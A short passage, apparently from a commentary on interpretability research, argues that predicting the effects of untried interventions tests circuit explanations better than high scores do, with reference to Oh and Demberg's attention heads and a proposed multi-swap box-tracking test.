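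Predicting the result of an untried intervention is a stronger test than a high score on the original one, because researchers select circuits for that score. Nobody selected Oh and Demberg's heads based on whether changes to the heads' queries and keys would cancel out, so the prediction that they would could fail, and it did in Llama. A successful prediction supports one explanation over another only if the two imply different results. Méloux and colleagues' 159 matches all passed the same interventions, so repeating those interventions would not reduce the number.

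A good candidate test for the box task is a series of swaps that all affect the box in the question, which Oh and Demberg leave to future work. A model that updates its record after each instruction could repeat the same step for each swap, but one that processes the swaps only when it reaches the question would have to combine them then, and the 38 heads that handle one swap might not be enough.
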